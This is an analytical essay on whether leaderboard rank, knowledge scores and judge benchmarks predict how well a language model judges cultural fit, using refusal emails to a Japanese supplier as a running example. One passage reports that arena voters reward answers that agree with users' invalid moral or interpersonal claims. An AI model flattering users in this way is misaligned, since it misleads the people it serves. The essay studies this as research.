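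The two sides seem to be measuring different things. Arena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. By a rough calculation, the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points if each received 3,000 votes. The larger simulated gains assume that voters really do like some variants more than others, and that advantage doesn't shrink with more votes. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It is less helpful to someone choosing a model to judge cultural fit, because the company keeps the variant that wins the most votes, and a trait that decides 2% of votes has almost no influence on that choice.

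The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Because noise can produce a gap this large, ranking four places higher is not a good reason to choose one model over another as a judge.

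Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Companies can learn from this traffic what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard consists of 500 requests taken from the site, and a language model grades the answers. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has no human votes and doesn't represent the leaderboard. It also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience.

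The study also found that the arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models almost entirely, while the official list of retired models named 47. Singh, Nan and colleagues note in their slides on the study that retiring models early can distort the ranking because users' requests change over time. A retired model's votes come from an older mix of requests than its successors' votes.

LMArena has since improved its correction for frequent pairings, in July 2025, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September it began labeling models it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It now also publishes a list of retired models. But LMArena still lets companies test several variants privately and sends the results only to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score and setting a strict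 limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### Which traits the votes reward

A high rating could still point to good social judgment if models that have it also tend to have the skills that voters notice. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked at how different skills relate to arena ratings. They gave 44 tests to 60 models and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same models tend to do well. This produced eight broad skills, which they named with help from language models. For the 13 models that also had arena ratings, they calculated the rank correlation between each skill and the rating:

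| Skill | Rank correlation with arena rating |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 |
| Reading long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Following instructions | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.12 |
| Fine-grained inference and bias | −0.81 |

The correlation for social and ethical judgment isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. Maimon and colleagues report a p-value of 0.058, though a standard two-sided test on 13 models gives about 0.19. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, a range that includes both no relationship and a strong one.

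The skill's name also suggests more than the tests measure. The two tests that contribute most to it are one on recognising toxic comments and MMLU, the general knowledge exam, and neither is strongly related to it. A model could do well on both without knowing how to word a refusal to a Japanese supplier.

Maimon and colleagues attribute the modest correlation to the requests, few of which give voters a chance to reward social judgment, even if they value it. This is the same dilution as in the calculation above. They suggest the −0.81 arises because voters find careful, neutral answers less helpful. A simpler explanation may be that the models that did best on this skill include small early ones, such as Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, which people may have disliked for other reasons.

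Agreeing with the user is a much more common trait. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. Across 12,759 arena comparisons, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in 51.8%.

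Some of this preference for agreeable answers is reasonable, because users are often right. The gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, but it reached 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which a good answer would usually dispute. In Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries, the gap for such invalid claims was −2.3 points, so people there slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The two datasets differ in their requests, instructions and participants, so we can't attribute the contrast to culture alone. The two answers in an Arena comparison also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for another reason.

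How openly to contradict someone is a question of pragmatics, and the right answer depends on the people involved. An arena rating reflects the preferences of whoever voted. An AI judge with the same preferences might reward a reply for validating a customer's unfair complaint when a local reader would have expected a tactful correction.

### Why rankings can match accuracy but miss cultural fit

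Despite these distortions, pairwise comparisons can rank models accurately when the questions have correct answers. Besides MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt tested this on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks), ranking between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation:

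$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt report a tau above 0.79 across the five benchmarks. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, four of the benchmarks had only 6% to 9% of pairs in the wrong order, a tau of 0.82 to 0.88. SimpleQA had 20% in the wrong order, a tau of only 0.60, so the 0.79 figure doesn't hold for every judge and benchmark. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own model family changed the rankings very little.

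This is good evidence that pairwise rankings can measure more than style. But the judge was looking for correctness, which the answer key also measures, while LMArena's voters have no set criterion.

The comparisons that correctness couldn't decide are more relevant to the refusal emails. In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on other cues. One was "echo", where a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. Changing only the echo moved the judge's chance of choosing a given answer from 81% to 29%, but the effect disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong. Rankings based only on the pairs that correctness couldn't decide still agreed fairly well with accuracy (tau = 0.68), so the more accurate models evidently also had more of the other traits the judge favored.

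When two refusal emails are both free of factual errors, there is no particular reason to expect the longer or more polished one to be better adapted to the culture and situation. If voters relied on those cues and chose the worse email, there would be no answer key to reveal the mistake.

Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but doesn't correct a bias that judges share. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time and its errors are random. After 1,000 comparisons between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong, the first will have about 600 wins and will rank higher, as it should. Now suppose a judge picks the direct email 60% of the time, whoever the reader is. After 1,000 comparisons on behalf of suppliers who prefer indirect refusals, the model that writes direct emails will have about 600 wins and will rank higher, though it is the wrong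 model for these readers. More comparisons will only make that result look more certain. Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to "this verifiable setting".

A good ranking can also come from poor individual judgments. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge thousands of LMArena comparisons and built a leaderboard from each model's verdicts. These leaderboards had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human leaderboard, but Cohen's kappa between the judges' verdicts and the individual human votes was only 0.15 to 0.23. Part of the disagreement came from ties. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. Human votes are also noisy, so no judge could match them all. But a developer who wants to know which of two emails to send needs the individual verdict to be right.

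The choice of judge can also reorder a leaderboard. Kargi and Salinas point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth.

Adding cultural fit to the judge's list of criteria may not solve the problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to grade answers on Arena-Hard Auto, the automatic benchmark built on the Arena-Hard requests, for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93. Good answers often do well on several criteria, but correlations this high suggest that the judges were mostly scoring their general impression of each answer instead of assessing each criterion separately.

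The five scores also left much of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without step-by-step reasoning. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, the criteria appeared to explain almost all of the variation, because the conversion had hidden the inconsistency. These judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may separate the criteria better. A developer can test this by giving the judge pairs of drafts that differ only in cultural fit. If the cultural score doesn't change, or if the correctness and completeness scores change with it, the cultural criterion adds little.

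## What does a knowledge score leave out?

MMLU-Pro's answer key settles what counts as correct, but it also limits the test to questions with the same right answer for every reader.

One question in the original MMLU asks when, under American sales law, a seller gives an implied warranty that goods are fit for a particular purpose. Its four options describe slightly different situations. In the correct one, the seller knows what the buyer wants the goods for and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a question that requires cultural or regional knowledge.

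In a matching task, a judge might compare two emails that a chatbot drafted for a company whose pumps have failed. The company had told the supplier, a long-standing Japanese partner, what it needed the pumps for. Both emails ask for replacements by the same date. The first opens with the warranty, which it describes correctly. The second thanks the supplier for its past help, describes the failure, asks the supplier to look into the cause, and mentions the warranty only at the end. The second would probably suit this supplier better.

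A model that can answer the exam question could catch a legal error in either email, but neither contains one. The exam question also indicates which rule is relevant. A judge asked only "Which reply is better?" has to notice without help that the first email is abrupt, partly because it leaves something out. If the judge grades that email alone, it can't use the other draft to see what is missing. If the supplier were Dutch, the first email might be the better choice, but the answer to the exam question would be the same.

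MMLU comes closest to testing this kind of judgment in a subject called Moral Scenarios, where the model decides whether people in short stories behaved wrongly. But the instructions specify "moral standards in the US", as Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) point out in a longer, earlier version of *Global MMLU*, so the model never has to work out whose standards apply.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

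Singh and colleagues took 50 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, and had 200 people review them, with at least three reviewers per question. The reviewers marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. If at least half of a question's reviewers marked the same kind of knowledge, the researchers labelled the question "culturally sensitive". They labelled the rest "culturally agnostic".

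By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. More than half of these needed only geographic knowledge. Among the questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were about Western culture. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. These shares imply that about 24% of all the questions require Western-centric knowledge. The paper's introduction gives 28%, but that figure includes every culturally sensitive question. East Asian cultures account for only 3.1% of the culture tags, so probably fewer than ten of the 2,850 questions require knowledge of Japanese culture.

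The share also varies widely by subject. Reviewers marked 68% of MMLU's humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only 2% to 3% of those in science, engineering and mathematics. They did not review MMLU-Pro, which includes added problems from a science and engineering website, so cultural knowledge probably counts for even less in its scores.

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models on the questions in 42 languages and compared each model's rank on the two subsets with its rank on the full sample. On average, 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The detailed results show that the paper's reported average shifts of 3.7 and 7.3 positions are totals for all 14 models. The average model therefore moved about a quarter of a place on the agnostic questions and half a place on the sensitive ones.

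Rankings changed much more in some languages. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, and in Malagasy one model fell five places. In English, the language of MMLU-Pro, four models moved by one place on each subset, so the models' order changed no more on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones.

The design also explains part of the difference in the other languages. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. Chance affects the ranking on the sensitive subset more because that subset is smaller. The subset also draws 56% of its questions from the humanities, so a model may move up because it is good at history or philosophy in general.

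Singh and colleagues also made a smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions in 15 languages. The rank changes they report for seven models total 43 on the agnostic half and 33 on the sensitive half. This weakens the evidence that culturally sensitive questions reorder models, compared with what the paper's summary suggests. Separating the two kinds of question is still useful because it shows how little of the score concerns any culture outside the West.

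### Translated exams and local ones

A translated American exam is still mostly an American exam. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether it can nevertheless stand in for local tests. They gave 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and tests that people had written in the local language, in Swedish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Danish. This produced seven pairs of rankings:

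| Local test | Content | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Extra variation explained | Evidence for added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A public broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
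| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

A tau of 0.89 means the two tests order only about one in 18 pairs of models differently. With SwedishFacts, it is about one in four.

The high correlations may overstate how much the tests have in common. The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and a very large model will beat a very small one on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether translated MMLU helped to predict the local score once they knew each model's size and how well it read the language. They compared two regressions:

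$$\text{local score}=a+b_1\log(\text{size})+b_2\,(\text{reading score})$$

$$\text{local score}=a+b_1\log(\text{size})+b_2\,(\text{reading score})+b_3\,(\text{translated MMLU})$$

The table's "extra variation explained" is the improvement from the first to the second. The researchers called the evidence robust if it was statistically significant and held up both when they resampled the models and when they removed any one model family. Four pairs met all three criteria. For SwedishFacts, translated MMLU added nothing significant (p = 0.242). The gain for Exam-ET was small, but there was little room for improvement because size and reading ability already explained about 95% of the variation in its scores.

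Translated MMLU was most useful where its subjects overlapped with the local test, as with the Swedish entrance and licensing exams. The amount of local content doesn't fully explain the pattern, because about 95% of the Danish citizenship questions are culturally sensitive and the rankings still agreed fairly well. SwedishFacts is the only test without answer options, so its weak agreement could come from its format, its local content or both.

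A developer choosing a judge usually compares a few strong models, and the rankings of those models on translated MMLU and a local test may match less closely than a correlation across 29 very different models suggests. In three of the seven comparisons, the same five models came top on both tests. In three others, including SwedishFacts, only three of the top five matched.

### Local facts and local votes

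For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, without any translation. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and models had to produce a short answer rather than choose one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 21 models, with 68.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 came second with 55.6, though newer models may do better.

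The models ranked differently on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions in English. Among the models with results on both tests, a version of Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second on SimpleQA and eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 went from seventh to third. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers selected questions. They used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao to find questions that were too easy, then revised or replaced some of those questions, which could have lowered the scores of related models.

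An overall score can also hide large differences between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese. It declined to answer 38.8% of all the questions, so some of that gap may reflect caution rather than ignorance. Most models were instead overconfident, and were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A developer therefore can't rely on a judge model's stated confidence to reveal gaps in its knowledge of the reader's culture.

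Models that know more local facts can also please local readers more. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, ran a two-week arena in which about 1,680 Basque speakers cast 12,890 votes on answers from 21 models, judging content and language separately. The models' average scores on Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with their arena ratings, and the correlation was especially strong for tests originally written in Basque. Average scores on English tests also correlated positively with the ratings, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

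An English score can be badly misleading. Of the 18 models in the arena with 8 billion parameters, the original Llama 3.1 had the highest average on the English tests, but it finished last in the arena, 174 points behind the next model.

BertaQA was an exception among the English tests. This quiz has one set of questions about the Basque Country and another about general topics. English scores on the Basque Country set tracked the arena ratings about as well as scores on the Basque-language version did. This suggests that both the content and the language of the questions mattered.

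The models with more local knowledge may have won more votes simply because they wrote better Basque, rather than because that knowledge made their answers more suitable for Basque readers. Nineteen of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3.1, and one of the main differences between them was whether the researchers had trained them on Basque text. That training would have taught a model both local facts and fluent Basque, and voters would notice poor Basque immediately. The two commercial models, which both wrote good Basque, didn't follow the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on all nine Basque scores that Sainz and colleagues compared, yet GPT-4o's arena rating was 35 points higher.

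### Using language in a conversation

Knowledge tests also leave out most of what happens in a conversation, where each reply has to fit the one before. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words. In another, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. A program checks whether the models follow the rules and reach the goal.

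The researchers compared five models' English results with the same models' rankings elsewhere. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with LMArena, 0.40 with the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. This fits their argument that static tests measure recall more than language use. But five models make only ten pairs, so each drop of 0.20 means one more pair in the opposite order.

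Hakimov and colleagues' games resemble the pump emails more than an exam does, because a player has to take account of a partner. But they don't measure tact, since a blunt negotiator that gets a good deal can score as well as a courteous one. The models also play the games themselves rather than judge someone else's messages.

### A minimum requirement

Chen and colleagues describe local knowledge as "necessary but not sufficient" for dealing well with a culture. A model needs the relevant facts to interpret text reliably, but it can have them and still apply them badly.

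A simple calculation shows how this works for a judge choosing between two drafts. Let $k$ be the share of pairs for which the judge knows the relevant convention, and $u$ the share of those in which it uses what it knows. If it guesses on all the others, its expected accuracy is

$$ku+\frac{1-ku}{2}=\frac{1+ku}{2}$$

Suppose two judges guess whenever they don't use the convention. One knows the convention for 90% of the pairs but uses it in only half of those, so its accuracy is 72.5%. The other knows it for only 70% of the pairs but is more accurate, at 78%, because it uses it in 80% of those. Knowledge still sets a ceiling, since a judge that knows the convention for half the pairs can't get above 75% even if it always uses it. A judge biased towards direct emails could do worse than one that guesses.

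A knowledge score can therefore help to rule out a judge, provided the questions concern the reader's culture. An MMLU-Pro score is a poor estimate of $k$ for the Japanese supplier because few of its questions are likely to concern Japan. Even an average over many cultures can mislead. On MSQA, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 scored 45.4 and 42.1 overall, but 30.1 and 17.7 in Japanese. There were only 83 Japanese questions, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a developer who needs a judge for Japanese emails should look at that result before the overall one.

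A developer may be able to make up for a model's low score by describing the reader's conventions in the judge's prompt. Letting the model search the web may be less reliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a Doubao model by 4 to 5 percentage points but didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute such failures partly to local sources being hard to find and partly to models making poor use of what they retrieve. With a written note, the judge doesn't have to find the information, but it still has to apply it to the draft.

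## Do models that rank higher also judge better?

A high rank could still point to a good judge if models that write good answers also tend to recognise them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their own answers and by how well they judged answers, and found a strong link between the two rankings.

For the first ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model and scored the model by its share of wins. For the second, the 15 models picked the better answer in the same pairs, and each was scored by how well its picks agreed with GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's kappa. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.839 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests. It was 0.938 on WildBench, which has a balanced mix of request types, and 0.971 on Arena-Hard, which has harder,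 more technical requests. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.971 is roughly what results when nearly every model swaps places with a neighbour in the ranking.

If models that write well also judge well, a test of judging should also rank them by how well they write. Liu and colleagues turned 2,671 of the Arena-Hard pairs into a benchmark called AlignEval, had 23 models judge them, and compared the results with the models' style-controlled LMArena rankings from April 2025. The correlation was 0.86 when GPT-4o's verdicts counted as correct and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. It was 0.81 when the same models judged pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. People's preferences determined both the HelpSteer3 labels and the LMArena rankings, so this result is good evidence that a high Arena rating goes with good judgment in general.

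### The pairs that GPT-4o couldn't settle

In the experiment with 15 models, GPT-4o's preferences were the standard for both good writing and good judging. A model with similar preferences will tend to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and to pick the same answers as GPT-4o, whether or not people would agree.

AlignEval's results show that a judge's rank can depend heavily on which model supplied the labels. With GPT-4o's labels, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second among the 23 judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and GPT-4o tied for seventh.

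The link also depended on having a capable referee. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with each of the 15 models, the correlations were generally much lower, especially with small models such as Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3 70B as referee, the correlation for Arena-Hard was still about 0.9. Although GPT-4o is a strong referee for technical requests, it may be a weak one for Japanese business manners.

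The researchers also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. This filter removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard ones. Without it, the correlations fell from 0.839 to 0.743 on AlpacaEval and from 0.971 to 0.793 on Arena-Hard.

The filter is reasonable for their purpose, because you can't tell which judges are right from a pair without a stable verdict. But pairs of adapted and unadapted responses may often resemble the ones it removed. If GPT-4o rated the two refusal emails about equally, its verdict could easily depend on their order, and the filter would remove the pair.

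GPT-4o might instead prefer the direct email in both orders. The pair would then stay in the test with the direct email marked as correct, even for the Japanese supplier, and judges that shared this preference would gain a point. In either case, a high correlation would be weak evidence that higher-ranked models are better at judging cultural fit.

This is an inference, since nobody has checked how many culturally adapted pairs such a filter would remove. The lower correlations without the filter don't settle the question either, because they mix clear and unclear pairs, and where GPT-4o was guessing, there was no correct verdict for a judge to reach. Testing whether highly ranked models do better on the close calls that matter to local readers would require labels from those readers.

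### A test in five languages

Judging safety is closer to judging cultural fit, because safety standards differ between places. A question about wine may be ordinary in France but unacceptable on a service in a country that restricts alcohol. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges on requests in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. Each judge read a request and a written safety policy, then labelled the request safe or unsafe. The researchers compared these labels with those of professional annotators.

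They also checked whether, among the ten general-purpose judges, the models that scored higher on other benchmarks were better at judging. The benchmarks were a shortened MMLU, Global-MMLU in the four languages other than English, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions that a program can check. In the heading for these results, they state that model capabilities "are not indicative of model judging capabilities".

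Scores on the two knowledge tests had an average correlation of 0.62 with judging performance on 779 requests in the four other languages, and 0.68 on 194 English requests that used recent slang or referred to recent events. These correlations are stronger than the heading suggests, but Alloula and colleagues base their conclusion on exceptions to the trend and on the lack of any predictor that worked across all their datasets. In Korean, for example, Tiny Aya had the best Global-MMLU score but was the worst safety judge. Its first place may also reflect noise in the knowledge scores, since it has only 3 billion parameters and was compared with models such as GPT-5.2. Instruction-following scores had no significant correlation with judging performance on any of the tasks.

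Ten models are too few to decide between these readings. A correlation of 0.62 across ten models just misses the usual 0.05 level of significance, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Including all 13 judges would not help much, since a study of that size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. The study also found that a judge's accuracy was unrelated to its use of background information or to how readily it followed a changed policy, but with so few judges, it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

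The best judge also varied with the material. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of the multilingual requests but the best judge of the recent English ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. Some of these differences in rank are probably due to chance, since there were only about 195 requests per language. Still, a developer who needs a judge for Japanese emails has little reason to trust a result from Korean.

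Clearer evidence suggests that judges often keep to their own standards when given different ones. When Alloula and colleagues removed the judges' ordinary safety policy, accuracy hardly changed, probably because the policy resembled what the models had learned in training. The researchers then tested two altered policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other was stricter and treated even neutral information about five sensitive topics as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under these policies, but the judges changed only about 5%.

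The judges could follow unusual instructions. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of sports and general-knowledge conversations. They had trouble when a new policy conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

Calling the labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed on the multilingual requests. Under the first altered policy, this raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe requests and accuracy on unsafe requests, from 57.5% to 68.1%. But neutral labels don't reliably help, because they lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when judges applied the stricter policy to chatbots' replies to these requests.

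The refusal emails could have a similar problem. Even if a developer tells the judge that this supplier expects an indirect "no", the judge may still mark both drafts by the standard it learned in training. A model's general strength is a poor predictor of whether it will adapt. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both strong models, but GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most to a new policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least.

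### Judges change places from test to test

If judging were a single skill, a good judge on one test would be a good judge on the next. The study of 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* checked this on three English benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the correct labels for seven of the judges, with each judge's place among the 21 in brackets:

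| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (joint 4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7th) | 0.606 (9th) | 0.879 (joint 4th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (joint 8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
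| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

In the paper's detailed results, Llama 3.3 70B moved 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, although the summary lists the largest move by any judge as 14. More than half of the judges moved at least four places between two of the tests.

Some of this movement means little because the MT-Bench scores are so close. The twelve judges ranked fifth to sixteenth are within 0.033 of each other, so a tiny change in kappa could move a judge several places. But close scores don't explain all of the movement. JudgeBench and RewardBench rank the 21 judges similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, while MT-Bench has a correlation of only about 0.51 with either of them. MT-Bench, which is based on expert preferences, therefore seems to measure something partly different from the other two. Cultural fit also depends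 on what readers prefer, so JudgeBench results may be a poor guide to it.

OpenAI's models show the same split over time. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can spot the correct answer, but rose only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench, which tests whether they can predict what experts would prefer. One possible reason for the small gain on MT-Bench is that the experts disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. GPT-5.4's judgments also depended more on the order of the answers than GPT-4o's did. All of these figures come from judges with built-in reasoning switched off, so the models might do better with it on.

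A lower-ranked model can even judge better than a higher-ranked one when the task is narrow. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 answers against a reference answer and compared the grades with those of three people. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, had the highest correlation with the human grades, at 0.880. GPT-4o came 29th (0.818) and GPT-5's chat version 33rd (0.809). Yet on the leaderboard that Liu and colleagues used, Llama 3 70B was 65th and a version of GPT-4o was 17th.

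General ability mattered at the bottom of the table, where a model with 1 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.02. It seems to have mattered much less above a certain level, since 36 of the 54 models had correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. The graders were given a reference answer, so extra knowledge gave them little advantage. Llama and Mixtral models also wrote the answers being judged, which may have helped judges from the same families, including the top two. All of the human graders worked in North America, so a judge that matched them perfectly might still be a poor judge for readers in Osaka.

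Strong models regain some of their advantage on harder tasks. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of long conversations about machine learning, biomedicine or finance. Each pair had a single planted flaw. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the type of flaw. The judges' ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their order was broadly the same in all three subjects.

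Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's leading model, came only 11th, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tried four new prompts, but none made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or its own predecessor, Opus 4.6. They suspect that Opus 4.7, which adjusts the length of its own reasoning, often used too little.

Part of that result comes from which model wrote the test. GPT-5.5, which wrote and checked the original conversations, ranked second. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A developer who uses one of the candidate judges to write test emails may therefore give that candidate an advantage.

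The planted flaws also reflect a particular idea of good communication. Two of the seven types are "evasion", where the assistant hedges around the main point, and "disorganized", where it buries the key answer. The email that calls an offer "difficult" would count as evasive, and the pump email that leaves the warranty to the end would count as disorganized. Hedging was a fault in the conversations that Tang and colleagues built, but a judge that has learned to treat it as a fault everywhere could mark down the drafts that suit the Japanese supplier.

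Overall accuracy can also hide a weakness that matters for the emails. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on different kinds of planted error, including answers that left out an important qualification. On 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but picked the more complete answer in only 36.7% of the omission cases. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, both in the bottom three overall, did best on omissions, with 56.7% and 51.7%.

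The two judges that scored best on omissions may have done little better than guessing, since there were only 30 omission pairs and a judge that guessed would have scored 50%. Their scores therefore don't show that weak judges are good at noticing what is missing. The other five scored between 33% and 38%, which is more worrying because it means they usually preferred the answer with the gap. The abrupt email about the broken pumps also leaves something out, and a judge that prefers short, confident answers could choose it for that reason.

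### Estimating a judge's quality from its votes

Perhaps a developer could skip the leaderboards and work out which judges are good from their votes alone. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, proposed a way to do this. They add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge }k\text{ prefers model }i\text{ to model }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

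Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the quality scores of the two models, and $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply judge $k$ responds to a difference in quality. A judge with a $\gamma$ near zero votes almost at random. The method estimates all of these numbers together from the votes, so the judges whose votes best match the emerging ranking influence it most.

Judges can differ greatly. In a pool of eight that the researchers deliberately made uneven, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.046 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two models' quality scores are half a point apart, Kimi would pick the better one about 85% of the time and the DeepSeek model about 51%. Size was a poor guide to $\gamma$ in this pool, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a value of 1.419, about 30 times that of the DeepSeek model.

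On Chatbot Arena data, weighting the judges this way produced a ranking of models that correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when every judge counted equally.

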